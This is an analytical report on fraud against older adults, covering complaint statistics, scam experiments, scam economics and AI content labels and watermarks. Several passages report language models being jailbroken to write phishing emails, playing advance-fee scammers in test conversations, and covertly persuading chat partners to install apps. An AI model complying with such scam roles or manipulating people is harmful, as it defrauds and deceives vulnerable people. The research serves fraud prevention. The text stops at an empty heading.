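In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, received 469,597 fraud reports from people aged 60 and over, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). About 123,000 of these reports (26%) mentioned a loss, with losses totaling about $3 billion. Among people of all ages who reported fraud in 2024, 38% had lost money, according to FTC figures.

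Younger adults were more likely than older ones to report losing money in 2024, but the typical loss rose with age, according to Fletcher (2025) in *FTC Data Insights*. The contrast is especially sharp in the 2025 Illinois data charted by Shimpi in *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often*. Among people who reported fraud, 41.5% of those aged 19 and under had lost money, with a median loss of $129, compared with 16.0% of those aged 80 and over, whose median loss was $1,500.

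Losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older people's loss reports to the FTC in 2025 but 70% of the money, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026). These losses raised the average for people aged 60 and over to about $24,000. Without them, it was under $8,000. The median loss was only $2,000 even among people aged 80 and over, and $305 among people in their 20s, according to *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025*.

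Wealth explains part of this pattern. If the same scam empties two people's accounts, the person with 40 years of savings loses more. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites this as one reason losses rise with age, and Novak notes that baby boomers hold about half of US wealth. A large loss is therefore poor evidence that the victim was easy to fool.

### Why complaints don't show who is most susceptible

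How often a group reports losing money depends on three things:

$$\text{loss reports per person} = \text{attempts per person} \times \text{share that succeed} \times \text{share of victims who report}$$

Only the second term measures susceptibility, meaning the tendency to act on a deception. Complaint data measure the product of all three. If scammers contacted older people twice as often as younger people but succeeded half as often, both groups would file the same number of loss reports.

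Comparing the share of reports that mention a loss doesn't solve the problem, because that share also depends on how many people report failed scams. For example, the Illinois percentages would result if 100 people aged 19 or under and 100 people aged 80 or over reported losing money, while the younger group also reported about 140 failed scams and the older group 525. Novak says older people are more likely to report scams that cost them nothing, which may explain part of the difference.

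Most victims never report the fraud. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) note in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* that older people may not realise they have been cheated, may forget, or may keep quiet out of shame or fear of losing their independence. The FTC estimates that people aged 60 and over lost between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025, including unreported losses. They reported nearly a quarter of that money if the lower figure is right, and only about 2.5% if the higher figure is right. The range is so wide because nobody knows how often people report very large losses.

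Reported losses also depend heavily on which agency collects the complaints. The two agencies' totals for the same year and age group were $7.7 billion and $3 billion. The FBI figure includes some losses that older people reported on behalf of a business.

### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI labeled 22,364 complaints from 2025 as AI-related, about 2% of the total. They accounted for $893 million, or 4% of losses. The label applies to any complaint that refers to AI, so it covers chatbot-written messages as well as deepfakes, and probably some scams that victims wrongly blamed on AI. It leaves out victims who never noticed the AI. The FBI suspects there are many, since complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams.

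AI came up in 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 and over and 2.4% of all other complaints. Scammers may have used AI less often against older people, or older people may have noticed it less often.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* puts the real cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. Its estimates for cryptocurrency fraud and for all online crime are also about seven times the FBI's. Using the same multiplier assumes that people under-report AI fraud as much as other fraud, which is doubtful if victims often fail to recognise AI. Novak notes that the FTC's report has no data on AI scams. So the share of fraud that involves AI is unknown, and the share that involves a cloned voice or face is even less certain.

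### How an impersonation scam works

The FTC (2025) describes a case from May 2024 that follows a common pattern. An older person received an email, supposedly from the FTC, warning of fraud involving their Social Security number. The person called the number in the email, and someone posing as an official asked for a $75,000 wire transfer to resolve the problem. The victim started the transfer but quickly realised it was a scam and reported it, and the receiving bank froze the money. Nothing in the FTC's account suggests that the scammers used AI.

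Such a scam begins with an email, phone call, text or pop-up. Many of these first messages only try to get the target to call back, and anyone who calls has already partly accepted the story.

The scammer then claims authority or affection, posing as an official, a bank, a company's help desk, a lover or a grandchild. The target has to judge authenticity at this stage, and a cloned voice helps most here, but even a poor imitation can work. In *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, a man in Hong Kong describes a caller who kept saying "uncle, uncle" and would not give a name, hoping that he would supply a nephew's name for the caller to use.

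People can also recognise a scam without judging the voice. A caller told another participant that he had won a lucky draw and asked for his name and identity card number. He replied that the organisers would already have his name if he had entered. This is closer to checking a headline against general knowledge, which older people do well, than to spotting a synthetic voice.

Scammers next create urgency by claiming that the account is under attack or that a grandson needs bail tonight. They also isolate victims so that other people can't raise doubts. Novak describes a woman in her 70s who lost $175,000 to scammers who posed as the actor Johnny Depp and instructed her not to tell her family about the payments.

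Payment is the last step, and by then the target is deciding whether to take a risk. Suppose that p is the chance that a plea for help is genuine, H is what someone would pay to prevent the harm it describes, and A is the amount the caller wants. If the only options are to pay or to ignore the call, paying seems worthwhile when

$$p \times H > A$$

A grandmother who is 80% sure that the voice on the phone is fake would still pay $5,000 if keeping her grandson safe were worth more than $25,000 to her. She would pass a detection test and still lose the money. Hanging up and calling her grandson would be better than either paying or refusing, but scammers use urgency and isolation to make that seem impossible.

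### What happens in simulated scams

Experiments that simulate scams avoid under-reporting because researchers can see how everyone responds. In late 2021, Yu and colleagues invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 85.6. The participants had consented to a long-running study of ageing but not to this experiment, which an ethics board approved. They all received letters, and some also received emails. An agent then phoned each of them up to twice about suspicious activity on a file connected to their Social Security and Medicare benefits.

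Yu and colleagues counted people as trusting if they spoke to the agent without scepticism or gave information that the agent wanted.

| | Never spoke to the agent | Sceptical | Trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Average age | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Financial literacy (out of 100) | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Unawareness of scams (1 to 7) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
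| Said they had been fraud victims before | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

Only 16.4% of the sample trusted the agent, but that was more than half of those who spoke to the agent. Trust was more common among people who called in (12 of 17) than among those who answered the phone (94 of 186). Dementia was as common among people who never spoke to the agent as among those who trusted the agent, so some of the people least able to judge the call may have avoided being fooled only because they didn't answer the phone.

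Cognitive decline matters, since dementia was much rarer among the sceptics, although 91 of the 106 trusting participants did not have dementia. When Yu and colleagues left out everyone with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer significant, but the trusting group still had the lowest awareness of scams.

The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, depressive symptoms, general trust or income. Nor did they differ significantly in earlier victimisation, though people who don't realise they were victims cannot report it, and those who do may become more careful. With about 100 people in each of the two groups who talked to the agent, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. It also measured people's usual condition, so it would have missed a fright that morning or a recent bereavement, either of which might make someone easier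 to deceive.

The similar ages in the three groups show only that age makes little difference among people who are nearly all very old. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* describes an experiment on people aged 18 to 100. Participants received simulated phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information, and did not know that the emails were part of the study. Vulnerability was associated with older age, lower cognition and a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

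Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older people who had volunteered for a study about emails. Twelve (11%) clicked a link, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The study had no younger group or human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that older people are unusually vulnerable or that AI made the emails more effective. Clicking a link is also several steps short of losing money.

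The message makes a large difference to whether people click. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), people clicked on 54% of AI-written emails, 54% of emails by human experts and 12% of emails sent to a control group. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment with 112 people, click rates were 19% to 28% for generic emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people had written using a set of rules about human biases. Some cues that put one person off an email led another to trust it.

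### Different scams work on different people

Older people's complaints to the FBI are concentrated in a few kinds of fraud. The table splits complaints that gave the person's age into three age groups. Business email compromise means posing as an executive or supplier, often through a hacked account, to get a payment. Sextortion means threatening to publish intimate images.

| Type of crime | Under 30 | 30 to 59 | 60 and over |
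|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 18% | 56% | 25% |
| Sextortion | 52% | 39% | 10% |
| Fake jobs | 25% | 62% | 13% |
| Business email compromise | 7% | 70% | 23% |
| Investment | 11% | 61% | 28% |
| Government impersonation | 13% | 58% | 29% |
| Romance and other false relationships | 10% | 43% | 47% |
| Technical support | 9% | 39% | 53% |

Some of these differences come from people's circumstances, since a retired person is unlikely to answer a fake job offer or have access to a company's accounts. Someone in their 20s who would hang up on fake technical support may still trust a stranger who claims to be their age and to want a relationship. The FBI says sextortion often begins this way.

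Experienced professionals can also be defrauded. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing. The scammers then held a video call with the employee and what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone on the call except the employee was a deepfake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

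The employee had been right to doubt the written message, and the deepfakes worked by removing that doubt. Seeing several familiar people agree probably made the request more convincing than one face would have. But business email compromise doesn't need deepfakes. Of the $3.0 billion in losses from it that people reported to the FBI in 2025, only about $30 million came from complaints that mentioned AI.

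### Is susceptibility a trait or a state?

If susceptibility to fraud is a trait, the same people should fall for scams repeatedly, and we should be able to identify them in advance. If it is a temporary state, almost anyone could fall for a scam that suits their circumstances and reaches them when they are vulnerable.

Vulnerability to fraud is clearly partly a trait, because people with lower cognition and lower scam awareness are at higher risk. But these differences are too small to identify which individuals are at risk. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the trusting group was fairly clearly less aware of scams than the sceptical group. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, though, a randomly chosen trusting person would be less aware than a randomly chosen sceptic only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

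A person's judgement can change a lot within a short time. The victim in the FTC's account believed the scammers enough to start a $75,000 transfer, then quickly saw that it was a scam. One of the volunteers who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's test was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the payment. That experience had not made him cautious enough to ignore the next message, so his susceptibility looks more like a trait, though a single case proves little.

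Repeat victims don't settle the question either. Scammers often go back to people who have already paid, for instance by offering to recover their money for a fee, so one loss can lead to another even if the victim is no more susceptible than anyone else. Heiding and Lermen's 12 clicks came from 12 different people, but that is weak evidence against a trait, because anyone who clicked learned at once that it was a test and would have been on guard when the next email arrived.

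A better experiment would send each participant several kinds of simulated scam over a year or more, reveal them only at the end, and record what was happening in the participant's life when each one arrived. This would show how far the same people fell for different scams and how much their circumstances mattered. Current evidence suggests that people differ modestly in their general susceptibility, and that the message and the situation have large effects. Some people are at higher risk than others in most situations, but screening by detection score or age would miss many of those who go on to lose money.

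## When does the average viewer's score mislead about harm?

Researchers usually test a safeguard on a sample of people and report an average, such as the share of fakes participants caught. Whether that average predicts harm depends on who receives the fakes and how much they stand to lose. It may still seem the best available guide, since nobody can reliably pick out future victims.

### Exposure, susceptibility and loss

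Suppose that person i receives $e_i$ deceptive messages, has a chance $s_i$ of acting on each one (by sending money, for instance) and loses $L_i$ each time. The expected harm to a population of N people is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \, s_i \, L_i$$

Susceptibility here means the chance of acting on a fake, not of failing to detect it. Dividing by N and rearranging gives the harm per person, where a bar means an average:

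$$\frac{H}{N} = \overline{eL} \times \bar{s} + \mathrm{Cov}(eL,\, s)$$

The covariance on the right is zero if the amount people stand to lose (exposure times loss) is unrelated to their susceptibility. The average is then all we need to know about susceptibility to calculate the harm. If the most susceptible people receive more messages or lose more each time they are fooled, the covariance is positive and the average understates the harm.

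### Two populations with the same average

The numbers in this example are invented. In one population of a million people, everyone has a 1.5% chance of falling for any given message. In another, 90% of people have a 0.5% chance and the remaining 10% have a 10.5% chance, so the average is also 1.5%. Each message works or fails independently of earlier ones.

| Campaign | Population | Payments | Distinct victims | Victims who pay more than once |
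|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message to everyone | Equal | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| | Unequal | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Ten messages to everyone | Equal | 150,000 | 140,000 | 9,300 |
| | Unequal | 150,000 | 111,000 | 29,300 |
| Ten messages to each of 100,000 people | Equal | 15,000 | 14,000 | 900 |
| | Unequal, aimed at the vulnerable tenth | 105,000 | 67,000 | 28,300 |

When everyone receives the same number of messages, the average predicts the number of payments exactly, but not the number of people who pay, because someone with susceptibility s who receives n messages has a chance of $1-(1-s)^n$ of paying at least once. After ten messages, the unequal population has fewer victims than the equal one but about three times as many repeat victims.

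Targeting has a much larger effect. A million messages aimed at the vulnerable tenth bring in seven times as many payments as a million spread evenly.

If a safeguard halves susceptibility only for the less vulnerable 90%, average susceptibility falls from 1.5% to 1.275%. That 15% improvement would look respectable in a trial, but the targeted campaign still produces 105,000 payments from 67,000 people. A safeguard that halved susceptibility only for the more vulnerable 10% would cut the average by 35% and halve those payments.

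An average can mislead in the same way when some victims lose more than others. Suppose everyone in the unequal population receives one message, and victims lose $2,000 if they belong to the vulnerable tenth and $500 otherwise. The average person stands to lose $650, so multiplying by 15,000 victims predicts losses of $9.75 million. The true total would be $23.25 million, because most victims come from the group that loses more per person.

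### Why an implausible story can pay

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gave a reason scammers might deliberately concentrate on the most susceptible people. The emails he discussed promise a share of a fortune in return for an upfront payment. On one website that collects them, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, even though many people already associated Nigeria with scams.

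Scam emails cost almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence. If someone writes back for two weeks, then becomes suspicious and sends no money, the scammer has wasted that time. Herley argued that an absurd story saves the scammer this effort, because sceptical people never reply.

In his model, a target who eventually pays yields a net profit of G, and a conversation with anyone else costs C. If d is the share of people who would pay, talking to everyone is profitable only when

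$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

If 1% of people would pay, for example, the profit from each of them must be more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation. To see how the wording of the email matters, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scammer writes to a million people, 100 of whom would eventually pay, yielding $1,000 each.

| | Plausible email | Outlandish email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who would pay | 80 | 40 |
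| Replies from people who would not | 10,000 | 100 |
| Profit if a wasted conversation costs $20 | −$120,000 | $38,000 |
| Profit if a wasted conversation costs $0.10 | $79,000 | $39,990 |

If each conversation costs the scammer $20, the scammer finds half as many victims with the outlandish email as with the plausible one, but only the outlandish email makes money. It would look almost harmless in a trial on average viewers, because nearly everyone would ignore it.

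Herley's explanation is plausible but unproven. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners with little money may copy a familiar format, and most of their emails may fail. Both explanations predict many emails about Nigeria, so counting them cannot show which explanation is right.

### What changes when AI makes conversation cheap

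In the invented example, the plausible email becomes the better choice once a wasted conversation costs less than about $4. AI could bring the cost far below that. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, asked ten language models to play a seller who offers free patio furniture and requests a delivery fee in advance. Eight of them complied in almost every conversation. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, about 1.5 cents each, including the buyer's side. The same model also played the buyer, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would pay.

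Under Herley's formula, with a fee of $35, talking to everyone is profitable if more than about one person in 2,300 would pay. If a human scammer's time cost $5 per conversation, more than one in eight would have to pay. Squire's figure leaves out the cost of creating accounts and moving the money, so the real threshold would be higher.

Cheaper conversation also lets scammers profitably pursue more people. Many vulnerable people may have escaped so far only because finding them was too expensive. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of people would pay, the profit from each is nine times the cost of a wasted conversation, and the scammer is fairly good at ranking prospects. The most profitable strategy is to pursue 34% of the people who would pay and 1.3% of everyone else. If a wasted conversation cost a tenth as much, those shares would rise to about 80% and 17%.

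Scammers who no longer need to put off sceptics can also tell more believable stories, which would put more people of ordinary susceptibility at risk. Total harm would rise but be spread more widely, so the average viewer's score might become a somewhat better guide to it.

This will happen more slowly in scams that take weeks. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam compounds, many of them trafficked workers. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the scripted work of finding targets and winning their trust, which a language model could plausibly take over. But insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI models, and that senior staff handled the final stage, when victims hand over large sums.

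Gressel and colleagues also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly a language model. At the end, 46% agreed to install an app the model recommended, and 18% agreed to install one the human recommended. That is only about ten people against four, and the apps were different. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. If the result holds up, AI would make people more susceptible to scams as well as more exposed to them.

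### Can scammers find the people most likely to pay?

Targeting works only if scammers know whom to target, and often they don't. Herley describes a catch-22 in which a scammer needs a very accurate way to pick out victims when they are rare, but needs many examples of victims to develop one. Targeting rich people doesn't solve this, because a rich person may be impossible to fool.

However, even a poorly targeted list helps a scammer. Suppose that 30% of the 100,000 people on the list belong to the vulnerable tenth of the unequal population, compared with 10% on a random list. Ten messages to each person would produce 35,000 payments, about a third of what perfect targeting achieves but more than twice the 15,000 from a random list.

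Victims also identify themselves by paying. After one message to everyone in the unequal population, 10,500 of the 15,000 people who paid belong to the vulnerable tenth. A second message to those 15,000 would succeed 7.5% of the time, five times the population average. A list of past victims is therefore valuable even if being defrauded makes nobody more gullible. The list would still omit nearly 90% of the vulnerable group, so the catch-22 protects people who have not yet paid.

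There is good evidence that scammers buy such lists. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*, two employees of the data broker Epsilon used its algorithms to predict who would respond to fraudulent letters, then sold the names. One client bought nearly 100 lists and defrauded more than 218,000 people of over $23.7 million, including more than 12,000 whom it defrauded over 20 times each. Another company, KBM Group, has admitted selling consumer lists to mail fraud schemes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recognizes World Elder Abuse Awareness Day*. Neither account gives response rates, so we don't know how much better than random the lists were. But a client who kept buying them presumably found them worth the price.

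Scammers can also pay someone else to find victims. Qurium (2025), a digital security organisation, analysed leaked records from a network of fraudulent investment call centres. The network paid marketers roughly $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit, even when that deposit was only $250, so it must have expected to take much more from that person later. The price also depended on how wealthy people in each country were likely to be. About 7% of the people who signed up later deposited money.

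Advertising systems can single out susceptible people without anyone intending it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the two reporters' articles on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system shows people what seems to interest them. A Meta spokesman said the documents gave a selective and distorted picture of how the company deals with fraud. Not everyone who clicks pays, but many scams require a click, so this mechanism would tend to make the covariance positive.

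People who have just lost money are another target. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a widower who lost $800,000 to a woman he had met online. Another scammer then offered, for a further payment, to put him in touch with the Secret Service to recover the money. The FTC has warned about such "recovery scammers", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Salt in the wound* (2026).

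### How concentrated are the losses?

The best data on repeat victims come from four American mail scams that offered psychic readings or sweepstakes prizes between 1999 and 2018. The data are only indirect evidence about synthetic media, but they record what victims paid, which complaints and surveys often miss. Postal inspectors seized the scammers' databases, which list 1,383,755 victims and 11,870,085 payments, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025).

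Mail fraud victims lost an average of $251 each, but a small group lost much more. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025) found in *Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance of Preventing Repeat Mail Fraud* that the 8.8% of victims who paid more than 20 times lost an average of $1,771 each and supplied 62% of the scammers' revenue. DeLiema and Langton (2021) report in *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* that the 10,000 most frequent payers sent money between 82 and 562 times and lost $4,700 each.

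Chance cannot explain why some victims paid so much more often than others. Victims paid between eight and nine times on average, but 38% paid only once. If they had all received the same number of letters and been equally likely to answer each one, almost all would have paid more than once, and at most about one in 4,000 would have paid more than 20 times. Age explains little of the difference, since victims in their 70s and 80s were only 9% more likely than those in their 50s to pay again, according to DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud*.

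Frequent payers may have been more susceptible, or they may have received more letters. The databases don't show which, because they don't record unanswered letters. On average, 201 days passed between a victim's first and second payments, but among people who paid more than 20 times, the gap between later payments shrank to 20 days. Scammers may have written more often to people who paid, or those people may have become readier to respond. The amounts hardly grew, staying around $23 per payment in the sweepstakes scams, so these people lost more by paying more often.

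Records of past payments can also show whom to help. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which postal inspectors sent some known victims a letter explaining that they had paid a scammer and that other scammers might contact them. The campaign reduced repeat victimisation, but such letters can reach people only after their first loss.

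## Whom do labels and provenance marks help?

Unlike the postal inspectors' letters, labels and provenance marks could help before anyone believes a fake or acts on it. But they mainly help people who notice a label, understand it and let it change their minds. Software could do much of the noticing and interpreting for viewers, but only when a fake carries a mark, and the most harmful fakes often carry none.

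### How the three schemes work

A signed provenance record is a statement about a file's history, attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group that includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its records are called Content Credentials. When a participating camera or generator makes an image, it records where the image came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. It also computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the image, and signs the record with a secret key. An app that reads Content Credentials can later check the hash and signature, look up the signer on a list of trusted signers, and display a badge if everything matches.

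These checks show whether anyone has tampered with the file or its record, but C2PA stresses that they can't show whether the content is true. Taking part is voluntary, and anyone can remove the record.

To benefit from a provenance mark, a viewer has to use an app that reads the records, notice the badge, open it and decide whether to trust the signer. On LinkedIn the badge is a small "CR", and clicking it shows which software or camera was involved, according to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*. C2PA's example viewer, Bob, receives an alarming video from a friend and immediately checks where it came from, but anyone who does that is already harder to fool than most people.

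An invisible watermark is hidden in the content itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses. After an image is generated, a neural network changes its pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a second network can later find the pattern. The watermark is designed to survive everyday changes such as compression, and can carry a short message about the image's source. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, so they try to make the watermark as difficult and expensive as they can to remove or forge.

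Viewers can't see the watermark, so they have to become suspicious and then run a check. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* tells them to upload the image and ask whether Google AI made it. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and offers a page where people can check one file at a time. If the page finds no mark, it gives no verdict on whether OpenAI's tools made the file, because marks can get lost (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

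Few people seem to run such checks. By May 2026, Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). People had used the check in Gemini 50 million times, according to a summary on daily.dev. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked items, and some checks were presumably on unmarked ones.

Visible labels require the least of viewers, who only have to see and understand them. Either the person who posts the content declares that it is AI-generated, or the platform adds a label after finding a mark. Some platforms, however, put the label in a description that takes a click or two to open.

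### Seven steps between a fake and a protected viewer

A label protects someone only if seven things happen. Someone has to apply a mark or declare the use of AI, the mark has to survive editing and uploading, and the platform has to display a label. The viewer then has to notice the label, understand it, believe it and act on it, for instance by ignoring the video or refusing to pay. Companies control most of the first three steps, but the last four depend on the viewer.

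Let D be the share of fakes that a platform displays with a label. If each probability below is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have, then

$$P(\text{label works}) = D \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{understood}) \times P(\text{believed}) \times P(\text{acted on})$$

The next table uses invented numbers for two groups of viewers. Each of the four human steps succeeds 90% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in the other.

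| | 90% group | 60% group |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms label 30% of fakes | 20% | 4% |
| Platforms label 90% of fakes | 59% | 12% |
| Platforms label 30%, and nobody can miss the label | 22% | 6% |

The second group does a third worse than the first at each step, but the label works for it about a fifth as often. Labelling three times as many fakes helps both groups but widens the gap between them from 16 percentage points to 47. Making the label impossible to miss helps the second group more, raising its success rate by two-thirds, compared with a ninth for the first group.

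To find how often the label works, researchers would have to follow the same people through all four steps. They can't get the true figure by measuring each step separately and multiplying. If the same 60% of the weaker group succeeded at every step and the rest failed at the first, the label would work in 18% of cases, not 4%.

### How often do platforms display a label?

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of the 516 posts (33%). Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded 17 files from ten generators. These are the shares that each platform labelled:

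| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Platforms have probably improved, but the two tests used different files, and 17 files are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

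Many failures happen because platforms don't read the marks. Free tools could detect signals in 15 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the OpenAI files they received, although those files had both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because those platforms don't check the field Meta uses.

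Platforms also remove marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. In a Washington Post test described by the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on a video. A labelled fake may therefore lose its mark when someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere.

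Files straight from a commercial generator are the easy case for labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They identified 43 deepfakes among 400 of the posts they found, and the platforms had labelled 14 (33%). With so few deepfakes, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 47%.

The three annotators counted only clear fakes, so they may have missed the most convincing ones. Five posts in their full sample of 500 carried a platform's AI label even though the annotators were unsure about them or saw no sign of AI. If those labels were right, they marked AI content that careful experts had failed to identify.

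### Who notices the label?

Some labels are easy to miss. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' larger collection of 10,722 posts, about 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the description. On TikTok and X, every label was directly visible.

In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) watched 15 sighted people and 13 blind or low-vision people explore posts that disclosed the use of AI. Eight of the sighted participants pointed out visible watermarks, such as a generator's name in a corner, and five interacted with one-line labels. None of the blind or low-vision participants did either. Only one person in each group explored the hidden descriptions without help. Zero out of 13 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in five. But the participants knew they were in a study of AI content, so people scrolling at home may notice even less.

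Blind people often use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. It can't read words that are part of a picture or video, where watermarks and many disclaimers appear. Some labels had no heading, so participants had to listen to all the surrounding content to find them. When a video started automatically, its sound competed with the screen reader. Instagram's automatic image descriptions covered what a picture showed but left out that AI had made it.

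Some of these problems affect sighted people too. On Instagram's mobile app, the label alternated with the location in the same spot, so one participant saw "New York" and assumed there was nothing more to read. Participants suggested putting the disclosure near the top of the page, under a proper heading, and presenting it before the video starts.

Deaf viewers can read a written label, but a spoken disclaimer is no use to them without captions. Ide and colleagues did not study deaf viewers as a group, and their 28 interviews were also too few to compare age groups reliably.

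### What do people take a label to mean?

An AI label describes how something was made, but viewers often want to know whether it is true. An accessibility specialist in Ide and colleagues' study called YouTube's label wording, "altered or synthetic content", "legalese" that would not help people with cognitive disabilities. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Epstein and colleagues, which found that people correctly connected the words "AI generated" with AI content. They took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

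Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested how such labels affect belief. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image. For the last group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, with either a label on a human-made image or no label on an AI image.

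The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't. The sizes are estimates for a typical post, calculated from the coefficients that Höltervennhoff and colleagues published.

| Claim | Image | Change in the share who believed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | Down about 3 points |
| True | AI-generated | Down about 5 points |
| False | Human-made | Up about 3 points |
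| True | Human-made | No clear change |

People treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and relied on labels even when a third of them were wrong. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but people became slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones (d′ fell from 0.47 to 0.41).

A label warning that content may mislead is closer to what viewers want to know than one that mentions only AI. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Wittenberg and colleagues found that both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging sharing. However, somebody has to judge whether each post is misleading, because software can't determine that from a provenance mark.

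The evidence is mixed on whether AI labels affect engagement. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other research in which engagement fell when content carried an AI label. If labels do reduce engagement, people who post AI content have a reason not to declare it.

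### Does a missing label make a fake more believable?

When only some posts carry a warning, people tend to trust the posts without one more. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, and it persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). This effect could explain why Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

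A missing label is a reason to trust a post slightly more, but it doesn't show that the post is free of deepfakes. Deepfakes made up about 11% of the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with search terms such as "war". Removing the labelled posts would have lowered that share to about 8%.

Partial labelling could even increase belief in fakes overall. Let a be the fall in belief when a fake carries a label, and b the rise in belief for fakes without one. If platforms label a share D of fakes, the average change in belief is

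$$(1-D)\,b - D\,a$$

If labels lower belief in labeled fakes by about three points and raise belief in unlabeled fakes by about the same amount, they reduce average belief in fakes only when they cover more than half of them. At 33% coverage, average belief would rise by about one point.

This calculation assumes that unlabelled AI fakes gain as much belief as false claims with human-made images did in the experiment. Most AI images there carried a label, so a missing label was evidence that an image was human-made. On real platforms, people who know that labelling is patchy may infer less from a missing label, which would make b smaller. An experiment that varied the share of AI images with labels could measure this effect.

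### When people believe the warning

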